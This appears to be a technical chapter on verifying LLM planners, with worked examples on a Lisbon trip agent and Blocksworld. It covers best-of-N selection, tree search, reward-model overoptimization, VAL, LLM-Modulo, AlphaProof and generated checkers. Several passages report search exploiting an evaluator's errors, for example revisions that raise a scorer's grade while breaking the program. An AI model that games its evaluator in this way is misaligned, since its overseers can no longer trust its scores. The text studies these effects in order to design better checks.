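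Even with unlimited compute and independent attempts, there is a limit to how much repeated attempts help, because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple model based on values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama writes a correct program in 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and in 13% of attempts on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

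| Attempt | Chance the task is hard | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to hurt than help. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, even the first isn't worth making. For the trip agent, the equivalent of a wrong program is a non-refundable booking on the wrong date, so the harm could easily be several times the benefit.

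A stronger planner's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data for 17 models and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the planner therefore can't reuse the old false acceptance rate. The higher rate doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because strong models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak planner succeeds 10% of the time with an $f$ of 5%, a strong one succeeds 90% of the time with an $f$ of 30%, and the tests accept every correct program. The weak planner's precision is 69% and the strong one's is 97%.

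Unlike a pass-or-fail test, an evaluator that gives scores has a threshold that can be adjusted for each planner. This may be enough to stop it from passing more of a larger planner's wrong answers than a smaller one's. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each planner, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would give.

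Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied programs that divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. With a perfect evaluator, the value of one more attempt after $k$ others on a task with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)^k$, which is highest when $p = 1/(k+1)$. After nine attempts, a tenth helps most on a task with a 10% success rate. It adds little on easy tasks, which the planner has probably solved already, or on nearly hopeless ones. Using success rates from a related model's past runs to choose the tasks raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per task. The improvement remained when the evaluator rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared on hard sets when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. The precision formula explains why. If the planner succeeds 2% of the time, an evaluator with no false rejections and an $f$ of 5% has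 a precision of only 29%, while one with no false acceptances has a precision of 100%, however many good answers it rejects.

### Errors over many steps

When the evaluator judges steps instead of finished plans, the bad steps it accepts compound as the planner's own errors do. Suppose the planner resamples each step until one passes, and 98% of the steps that pass are right. If the steps are independent, every step of a 20-step plan is right with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. For the whole plan to be right 90% of the time, about 99.5% of the steps that pass must be right.

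An imperfect evaluator can still make a large difference. A planner that gets 90% of steps right completes a 20-step plan without an error only 12% of the time. If an evaluator accepts 95% of the planner's good steps and 17% of its bad ones, 98% of the accepted steps are correct, and the chance of a correct plan rises to 67%.

False rejections also compound, as in the earlier six-step example. If an evaluator has a 5% chance of permanently pruning each correct step, a single workable 20-step path survives with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

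Resampling solves this second problem if there are other good steps and the evaluator judges them independently. With two good options at every step, the chance that the evaluator prunes both is 0.25%, and a workable path survives all 20 steps 95% of the time, or 99.7% with three options. Resampling doesn't help when only one step works and the evaluator always gives the same verdict on it. In the three-block task, for example, moving C to the table is the only good opening, and a faulty constraint checker that rejects this move will reject it every time the planner proposes it.

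A critic may return a different verdict when queried again, so repeated queries give a bad step more chances to pass. A bad step with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent judgments. Querying the critic repeatedly is useful if the program averages the verdicts, but not if it stops at the first "yes".

More resampling at individual steps cannot fix the false acceptances, because 67% is already the success rate when the program resamples until something passes. A sound and complete checker for the finished plan would catch any invalid plan that results, and the program could then start again. With a 67% chance of success per run, three independent runs would produce at least one valid plan 96% of the time. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, since a planner tends to fail at the same hard steps in every run.

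### An oracle with adjustable accuracy

The best-known estimate of the accuracy that tree search needs comes from Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. Their planner was CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, a 2023 model that was weak even on some of the tasks they chose. It wrote database queries in SQL for questions from two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K school mathematics problems. They compared three ways of using an evaluator:

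- Re-ranking was best-of-N selection with five complete programs.
- Iterative correction revised the best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if its score was very high or stopped improving.
- Tree search built the program one SQL clause or line of Python at a time. It completed each partial program in several ways, scored the completions and gave the partial program the highest of those scores.

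Chen and colleagues controlled the evaluator's accuracy by adding random errors to an oracle that compared each program's output with the correct one. At 90% accuracy, for instance, the oracle returned the opposite of the true score one time in ten.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. On the SQL tasks, every method needed about 80% evaluator accuracy to beat a single attempt with no evaluator. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at 80% or below, but improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake them there. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods, mainly because it generated more completions.

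Giving each step the highest score among its completions is probably part of the reason tree search needed such an accurate evaluator. Suppose a bad step leads to five wrong completions. An evaluator with 90% accuracy has a 41% chance of scoring at least one of them as correct, which makes the bad step look perfect. At 80% accuracy, the chance is 67%.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the oracle with language models. They measured how often each model gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. In half of the errors they inspected on Bird, CodeLlama-13B had preferred a query that didn't run. They therefore automatically scored programs that failed to run as zero, and later also showed the evaluator what each program returned.

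| Evaluator and task | Program text only | With a check that it runs | With its result as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, Bird | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, GSM8K | 62.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Spider | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bird | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

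On the SQL tasks, most of the improvement came from checking whether the program ran, which needs no judgment from a model. The check also saved time. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on Bird, the two additions cut tree search from 405 seconds per question to 263, though re-ranking took only 18 seconds.

The better evaluators also raised the final success rate, but they didn't make the elaborate searches worthwhile. The table shows the results on Spider, where a single attempt solved 62.3%.

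| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B trained to judge programs, text only | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| The same, with run check and result | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with run check and result | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Perfect oracle | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had reached 90% accuracy on Spider pairs, but tree search gained nothing from using it as the evaluator. That figure counts pairs ranked correctly, while the simulated oracle's accuracy counts correct verdicts on single programs. The oracle's mistakes were also random, whereas a language model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs. An evaluator that reaches 90% accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore still be too weak for a search that keeps generating new candidates.

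Chen and colleagues examined 163 cases in which re-ranking succeeded and one of the other methods failed, using the strongest evaluator for each type of task. In 103 of them, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one, which they call a discrimination error. In the other 60, the search ended before it found a correct program, an exploration error. In 15 of the 37 failures of iterative correction on Spider, the agent wrote the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. A longer search could fix some exploration errors, but it would also give the evaluator more wrong programs to misjudge.

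Newer tests cover only parts of this question. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) reused the Spider set-up with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it gives a verdict. The model ranked 51.3% of pairs correctly, or 78.5% with a check that the query ran. With this model as the evaluator for re-ranking, 56.0% of queries were correct, compared with 54.0% with CodeLlama-13B. Anjum did not test tree search, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about the evaluators available in 2026.

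*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria made language models better evaluators, which improved best-of-N selection on long agent tasks. Results also depend on the search method. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of a standard AlphaZero-style tree search on GSM8K levelled off and then declined as the search budget grew, while a version with a different rule for choosing branches kept improving. The 90% threshold is best read as a result for CodeLlama-13B and one kind of tree search. The precision formula gives a better estimate for a current planner if the developer measures $p$, $t$ and $f$ on that planner's own output.

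### Why searching harder finds the evaluator's mistakes

In the resampling formula, more attempts never lower the chance of success on a given task, but they can when the program returns the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the trip agent drafts $N$ trips and returns the one rated highest by a scorer that gives cheaper trips higher scores. Of the drafts, 30% are good and score well, 69% are bad and score poorly, and 1% leave out the hotel, so they look cheapest and score highest. The agent returns a good trip if at least one draft is good and none leaves out the hotel, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.69^N$. This is 30% for one draft, peaks at 88% for ten, and falls to 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The scorer is wrong about only 1% of drafts, but a large enough search will almost always find one of them. If the agent instead picked at random from all the drafts that scored well or better,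 about 97% of its choices would be good, however many drafts it wrote.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and defined the true score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its choices and used as evaluators. A language model from the GPT-3 series wrote $n$ answers, and the program returned the one that the evaluator scored highest. As $n$ grew, the true score of the returned answer first rose and then fell.

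Gao and colleagues describe the curve with the formula $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $R$ is the gain in true score, $d$ measures how far selection has moved the output away from the planner's usual answers, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. For best-of-$n$, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Because $d$ grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, the decline may appear only in a very large search. They chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

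Part of the effect comes from selecting plans with lucky errors. An evaluator's score is the plan's true quality plus some error, so the plan with the highest score is likely to have an error in its favour. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a plan that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. The score is too optimistic, but true quality would still rise with it. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the decline. One possibility, illustrated by the trips without a hotel, is that errors are largest among the plans with the highest scores.

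Training the evaluator on more data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model providing the true score and Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters as evaluators. The highest true score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. Their largest training set had 500 times as many comparisons as their smallest, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ was only 40% higher.

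Search over partial plans has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that beam search fell behind plain sampling as the searches grew larger. They also tested the first selection separately, with the planner writing up to 256 candidates for the first step. With more candidates, more problems had at least one workable path, but the evaluator's success at keeping a workable path rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell.

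The losses were greatest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a search would be most useful. With 32 complete solutions per problem, search guided by an estimate of the chance of success solved 3 percentage points fewer of the easiest MATH problems than plain sampling, and 24 points fewer of the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on those problems grew to 33 points. These comparisons favour plain sampling for the same reason as the earlier ones, but they are consistent with the precision formula. Good paths are rarer on hard problems, so the same error rates do more damage.

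Revision can also raise an evaluator's score without improving the answer. In the GSM8K tests by Chen and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B often added explanations in ordinary language when asked to correct a program. These explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the evaluator's score, but the program no longer ran. When CodeLlama-13B was also the evaluator, accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. Adding the run check and the program's result raised accuracy to 42.2%.

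How far to trust the highest score depends on the task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker evaluators, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the MATH-500 problems, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

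A developer can't tell from the evaluator's scores when more search starts to lower the true success rate, because the highest score never falls as the search adds candidates. The developer can find that point by running the search at several sizes on tasks with known answers and comparing the success rates. Iyengar similarly used a small labelled sample to choose the planner, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best ones in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

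## Writing constraint checkers for plans

A constraint checker can be as accurate as an oracle if its rules are right, its facts are up to date and each rule runs at the right point in the search.

### From a request to a program

The developer first lists every condition that a finished plan must meet. For the trip to Lisbon, the flight must land by 18:00 on Thursday, the flight and hotel together must cost no more than €600, the hotel must cover two nights, and the plan must include both a flight and a hotel.

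For each rule, the developer then asks whether a later step could repair a violation. If not, the checker can test the rule at every step and prune any partial plan that breaks it. The deadline is one such rule, because choosing a hotel later can't change when the flight lands. The budget is another, because prices are never negative. If the plan could include a refund or a voucher, a partial plan might go over €600 and come back under it, so the checker would have to wait before rejecting it. In Blocksworld, the checker can also reject a plan as soon as an action's preconditions are not met.

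A checker should apply other rules only to complete plans. Every trip plan starts without a hotel, so a checker that required one from the first step would reject every plan. In Blocksworld, a checker should likewise test the goal only in the final state.

In Python, the trip checker could look like this:

```python
from datetime import datetime

DEADLINE = datetime(2026, 12, 10, 18, 0)  # Thursday, Lisbon time
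BUDGET = 600                              # euros

def check_trip(flight, hotel, cheapest_hotel, finished):
    fails, unknowns = [], []

    # Rules that no later step can repair
    if flight and flight["lands"] is None:
        unknowns.append("landing time missing")
    elif flight and flight["lands"] > DEADLINE:
        fails.append(f"lands {flight['lands']:%a %H:%M}, limit Thu 18:00")

    if hotel and hotel["nights"] != 2:
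        fails.append(f"hotel covers {hotel['nights']} nights, not 2")

    costs = [flight["price"] if flight else 0,
             hotel["price"] if hotel else cheapest_hotel]
    known = sum(c for c in costs if c is not None)
    if known > BUDGET:
        fails.append(f"costs at least {known} euros, limit {BUDGET}")
    elif None in costs:
        unknowns.append("price missing")

    # Rules for finished plans only
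    if finished and not (flight and hotel):
        fails.append("flight or hotel missing")

    if fails:
        return "fail", fails
    if unknowns:
        return "unknown", unknowns
    return "pass", []
```

The program uses the price of the cheapest hotel until the agent chooses one. It returns "fail" if the plan breaks any rule, even if other facts are missing.

| Plan | Result | Reason |
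|---|---|---|
| €310 flight, no hotel yet | Fail | Lands Thu 21:15, limit Thu 18:00 |
| €390 flight, no hotel yet | Fail | Costs at least 630 euros, limit 600 |
| €390 flight, hotel prices not yet known | Unknown | Price missing |
| €340 flight, no hotel yet | Pass | |
| €340 flight, no hotel, finished | Fail | Flight or hotel missing |
| €340 flight, €240 hotel, finished | Pass | |

For a partial plan, "pass" means only that the plan has broken no rule in a way that later steps can't fix. The result is "unknown" when the checker lacks a fact it needs, such as the cheapest hotel price when the search tool returned only the first page of hotels. The agent should then look up the missing fact and run the check again. An "unknown" plan can stay in the search, as in CORE, but the harness should block a payment unless the result is "pass".

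### Replaying a plan with VAL

Planning researchers wrote general-purpose plan checkers long before language models. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator first built to check the several thousand plans that programs produced in an international planning competition. The developer writes each domain's rules once, in PDDL, and the same program checks plans for any domain.

VAL replays the plan from the initial state $S_0$. If the preconditions of action $a_i$ hold in state $S_i$, it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true:

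$$S_{i+1} = (S_i \setminus \text{delete}(a_i)) \cup \text{add}(a_i)$$

Validators of this type also check that every object in the plan exists and has the right type, as *SCOPE* (2026) explains.

In the earlier three-block task, the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. Suppose the planner fails to account for C being in the way and proposes four actions: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

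| Action | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A and B on the table, C on A, B and C clear, hand empty |
| 1. Pick up B | B clear, B on the table, hand empty: all true | A on the table, C on A, C clear, hand holding B |
| 2. Stack B on C | Hand holding B, C clear: both true | A on the table, C on A, B on C, B clear, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A on the table, hand empty: true. A clear: **false** | VAL stops |

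A plan can also miss the goal even when every move is legal. If the planner moves C to the table and then stacks A on B, both actions are possible, but the validator reports that B is not on C, which the goal requires.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. Howey, Long and Fox added repair advice. For the plan in the table, the advice would be to make "A is clear" true before the third action. It gives the missing condition but not an action that would achieve it. A planner that follows it literally will take B off C, put it down, move C to the table and start again, which leads to the ten-action plan. The original mistake was the first action, although the plan didn't fail until the third. Finding such earlier mistakes requires methods such as the conflict cores in CORE. VAL would accept the ten-action plan because the PDDL files don't contain the six-action limit,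 so the developer would have to add that rule separately.

Rules about time and resources need more care than rules about blocks, because quantities can change during an action. Howey and colleagues were also working on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar panels charged it and instruments drained it. A checker that looked at the charge only when an action starts or ends could miss a drop below the minimum in between. One of their examples is the condition $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ for every time $t$ between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is −1 at $t = 1$. VAL therefore looks for the points where such a curve crosses zero, so it can handle only types of curve whose crossings it can find.

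### LLM-Modulo's bank of critics

VAL can be one of several evaluators in LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues in which outside evaluators, called critics, check a language model's plans. A critic can be a program or a model. The language model drafts a plan and may also translate it into the format each critic needs, such as a timeline for a critic that checks for overlaps. The critics examine the draft separately, and a controller combines their objections into one new prompt. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept the plan or the budget runs out.

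The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, or a full list of errors. A critic can also suggest a replacement for part of the plan. People help write the rules once per domain and complete the request once per problem, but they don't take part in the loop because checking every draft would take too long.

The system's guarantee covers only the rules that the hard critics apply, not style, even if a style critic also approved the plan. The system may also fail to find a plan. In 2023 tests with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a delivery domain. It solved only about 10% of problems in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan.

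### Results on TravelPlanner

The best-known test of LLM-Modulo uses *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States. A typical request is for three days in Myrtle Beach, starting from Washington, on a budget of $1,400. The plan must name the transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day. When GPT-4-Turbo also had to find the flights and hotels with tools, it produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests.

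In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used an easier setting in which the prompt already contained all the travel data. They turned the benchmark's own grading code into three kinds of critics. Format critics checked that a program could read the plan. Hard critics checked the budget, room type, cuisine and transport. "Commonsense" critics checked, for example, that the plan didn't repeat restaurants or include places missing from the data. A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), tested newer models. In one example, the planner received combined feedback that a room in Myrtle Beach broke its minimum-stay rule and that the breakfast on day three wasn't in the data.

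Both studies used the same 180 requests and allowed ten rounds.

| Planner | One attempt | With LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The critics were the grading code, so they acted as an oracle. The remaining failures are therefore requests for which the planner wrote no acceptable plan in ten rounds. A developer who writes the rules from scratch should expect some errors in the critics as well.

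With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the full set of critics led to nine acceptable plans. On their own, the commonsense critics led to five, the hard critics to three and the format critics to two. These numbers are small, but they suggest the critics work better together. GPT-4-Turbo's first drafts show why one type of rule isn't enough. They met 85% of the commonsense rules and 52% of the hard ones, but only 4.4% of the plans met them all.

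The follow-up also varied what the planner received after a rejection. On a task of finding meeting times, GPT-4o-mini did worse when told only that a time didn't work than when given the reasons. Giving it just the first reason helped about as much as giving it the full list. On TravelPlanner, the follow-up also tested deleting any accommodation a critic had rejected from the data in the next prompt. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Deletion works like pruning, so it is safe only when the accommodation would break a rule in every possible plan.

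In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash up to 800 attempts per request and used a program to check each plan. A single attempt succeeded 5.6% of the time. With 800 independent attempts, at least one plan passed for 55.6% of requests. Their method, Mind Evolution, reached 95.6% with the same maximum number of attempts. It keeps a population of plans, favors those with higher scores, and has the model combine and repair up to five at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved all the remaining requests. The method needs a checker that returns a score and an explanation, because a bare "fail" doesn't distinguish a plan with one broken rule from a plan with six.

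Another approach is to give the rules to a solver, a program that finds a plan itself. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate each request into code for a constraint solver. Their system solved 93.9% of the test requests. They cite 65% for LLM-Modulo with o1-preview, an early reasoning model that solved 10% by itself. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a solver can be far cheaper when it fits the problem. But a checker is easier to write because it only has to judge a plan that already exists. Each rule can be ordinary code, while a solver needs all the rules and choices in a form it can search.

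All these planners date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones perform much better but still break rules. On *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of the individual requirements on average, but only 63% of its plans met every requirement.

### AlphaProof checks every step

In the TravelPlanner studies, the checkers ran on complete plans. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a checker tests every step. The paper's system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematics. A state consists of the known facts and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that changes the state, for instance by splitting one goal into two.

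At each new state, a neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes several tactics and estimates the number of steps left. Lean then tries each tactic. The program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The search uses a formula much like the one in LATS to choose where to continue.

Lean checks whether each step is legal, but a legal step may not lead to a proof, so the search uses the learned estimate to rank the legal steps. If $n$ steps remain, the search gives the state a value of $\gamma^{\,n-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state one step from the end has a value of 1, and a state ten steps away has a value of about 0.39. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search works first on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs every part.

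A wrong estimate wastes time by sending the search to the wrong place, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof. Lean can discard a useful tactic that exceeds the time limit. To test one part of a proof at a time, the program temporarily marks the other goals as solved. A separate run of Lean therefore checks the complete proof at the end and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

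Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof solved more problems when it searched longer. Its success rate on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems rose from 33.2% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips to 43.7% with 12 hours. As long as the final check is sound, AlphaProof can't return a false proof however long it runs, whereas a search that returns whatever a flawed scorer rates highest can return a wrong answer.

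At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on variations of each. Some of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof filtered them by quickly disproving most of the wrong ones.

### When the rules are wrong

Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. A language model trained for the same task correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems, doing better in algebra (81%) than in combinatorics (33%). This was good enough for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. But a proof of a mistranslated problem is useless to someone who wants an answer to the original one.

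The trip checker above has an error of this kind. It counts the nights at the hotel but doesn't test the check-in date, so a room from Friday to Sunday passes even though it leaves the user with nowhere to sleep on Thursday.

The deadline may also be wrong. The user asked to be in Lisbon by 18:00, and the program requires the flight to land by then. If the user has a dinner in the city centre at 18:00, landing at 17:20 is probably too late. The €390 flight lands earlier but is over budget, so no trip on the list would work. The agent should then tell the user which requirements conflict. The system by Hao and colleagues does this by having a language model read the solver's list of incompatible constraints and suggest a change, such as a larger budget. This led to workable plans for an average of 82% of the requests in one set of impossible requests and 92% in another.

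Rules can also be too strict. *NL2Plan* (2024) used a language model to turn short descriptions into PDDL. One task was a puzzle about changing a set of chosen points in a network, one point at a time, so that no two chosen points are ever connected. The model's rule for swapping points didn't allow a chosen point to be replaced by its neighbour, although this is legal because the old point leaves the set. A validator using that rule would reject valid plans. People make such mistakes too. When Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested meeting scheduling, they found that the benchmark accepted only one answer per problem, even when several times worked, so they had to rewrite the grading code.

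Some errors in a specification are easy to detect automatically. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), an agent that writes PDDL files uses VAL to find syntax errors and a classical planner to check whether any plan reaches the goal. If none does, the report includes facts such as how many actions have impossible preconditions. These tests can detect an unreachable goal but usually not a missing rule, because leaving out a rule usually makes a problem easier to solve. To find missing rules, the developer can run the checker on plans that people have already judged and look for bad ones that it accepts.

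### Checkers written by language models

Language models can write much of the code for constraint checkers. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each TravelPlanner critic, the layout of the data and the format of the plans. The eight critics it wrote needed only small corrections, such as fixing a function call, to work as well as the originals. But the researchers already knew which rules they needed and had correct code to compare against.

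Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start without a list of rules. Their method needs a description of the task and a set of model outputs labelled good or bad. It then searches for a small set of Python functions that reproduces the labels:

1. A language model writes up to three sets of functions.
2. The program runs each set on the labelled outputs and records its errors.
3. It picks the most promising set to revise, using the score below.
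4. A critic call examines examples of false acceptances and false rejections and explains what went wrong.
5. Another call writes up to three revised sets, which join the others as candidates.
6. After 20 rounds, the program returns the set that best matches the labels.

The score for choosing a set is

$$\text{F1} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma g$$

F1 is a standard measure that balances false acceptances against false rejections. The second term raises the score of sets that the search has rarely revised. Here $t$ is the number of times the search has chosen this set, and $T$ is the total for all sets. A larger number of functions, $m$, lowers the score, since a long list of rules is more likely to fit chance features of the examples. The last term is a bonus, with $g = 1$ if the set correctly judges more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad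 ones, and $g = 0$ otherwise. The bonus works against checkers that accept or reject nearly everything.

The final sets had between one and six functions. The table below shows their F1 scores out of 100 when GPT-5.4 wrote the code. The last column shows the scores of the same functions on answers from a model that was not used in the search.

| Task | First draft, GPT-4.1's answers | After search, GPT-4.1's answers | After search, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers |
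|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Multi-step function calls (ComplexFuncBench) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The function-call task is the closest to planning, and its results depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On the other model's answers, GPT-5.4's functions did no better than its first draft. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions scored 96.4 on the original answers and 74.3 on the new ones.

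These scores probably overstate how well the functions would work on new tasks. The scores in the middle column are from the best runs, measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search, and those in the last column are for a different model on the same tasks. A language model also extracts details such as the final answer before the Python code runs, so an extraction error can change the verdict. The method therefore produces useful filters, but not sound checkers. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let GPT-4.1 call the functions before it answered, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on instruction following, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls.

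### Checking only some of the requirements

Many tasks have no complete list of rules. A traveller may want a relaxed trip or a hotel that suits an elderly parent, and may not think to mention either. In 2004, Howey, Long and Fox made the same point about space missions, where some goals were political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change, and no planning language could express them. Their answer was to write down the essential conditions and use VAL to check at least that the plan could be carried out.

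How much a checker helps depends on why plans fail. *TREK* (2026) tested travel agents on 533 solvable requests. GPT-5.6's plans could physically be carried out 86.3% of the time but met every requirement only 46.2% of the time. A perfect feasibility checker would remove the 13.7% of plans that could not be carried out. About 54% of the remaining plans (46.2/86.3) would then meet every requirement, a verifier gain of 7 points. Invented details affected 5.1% of plans, and a second checker that removed those too would raise the share to at most 57%.

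Most of the remaining failures came from needs that the traveller had stated or implied. The developer can write code to check stated needs, such as a city that the trip must include, but implied needs require another evaluator or a question to the user. Partial checkers are still worth running first, since they take almost no compute and a plan with an impossible connection is useless even if it otherwise suits the traveller.

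The harness should record which rules a plan has passed instead of marking the whole plan as correct. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, where each specialist can give only a "no objection" certificate for their own area. The trip agent can then tell the user that it has checked the arrival time and the price, but not whether the hotel is quiet.

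## Testing tool calls and their outputs

The trip checker applies the user's limits to prices and times that come from the search tool. If the tool returns a price for the wrong night, the checker compares that price with the user's limit and passes the trip. Tests on tool calls can catch such errors when the fact enters the plan. Some tests run before the call, before a mistake has any effect, and others need the result.

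### Before the call

The harness first has to parse the planner's text as a call. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-fixing agent that must write exactly one parseable action per turn. If the harness finds no action, or several, it runs nothing and sends the model an error message.

The next check compares the call with the tool's schema, which lists each argument's type and allowed values. The hotel search needs a city, a check-in date and a positive whole number of nights, so the schema check rejects "Thursday" as a date and zero as a number of nights. It accepts any valid date, even if the user asked for a different one, so a further check compares the arguments with the user's request, which the harness stores as data (Lisbon, 10 December, two nights).

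A call that changes something can also include what the planner expects to find. Kozuchi's editing tool ties each edit to the line the agent expects there, which prevents many corrupted edits. Similarly, the `book` tool could require the expected price and make no payment if the price has risen.

Kozuchi produced patches (sets of code changes) for 495 of 500 tasks, and 494 of them applied cleanly. It still failed 126 tasks, 115 of them with a patch that applied but did not fix the bug. Almost none of the 126 failures were format errors. Bahrami and colleagues did not run the agent without its format checks, so the benefit of those checks is unknown.

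### Trial runs and error codes

Some tools offer a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it. For example, a booking service might return the full price with taxes before charging the customer. If a tool has no dry run, the harness may be able to run the call in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Coding agents usually work this way, so a bad command damages only the copy. In the SQL experiments described earlier, checking that a query ran accounted for most of the evaluator's improvement. But a sandbox can differ from the real system. For example, a test copy of a hotel site won't show that the last room has just been booked.

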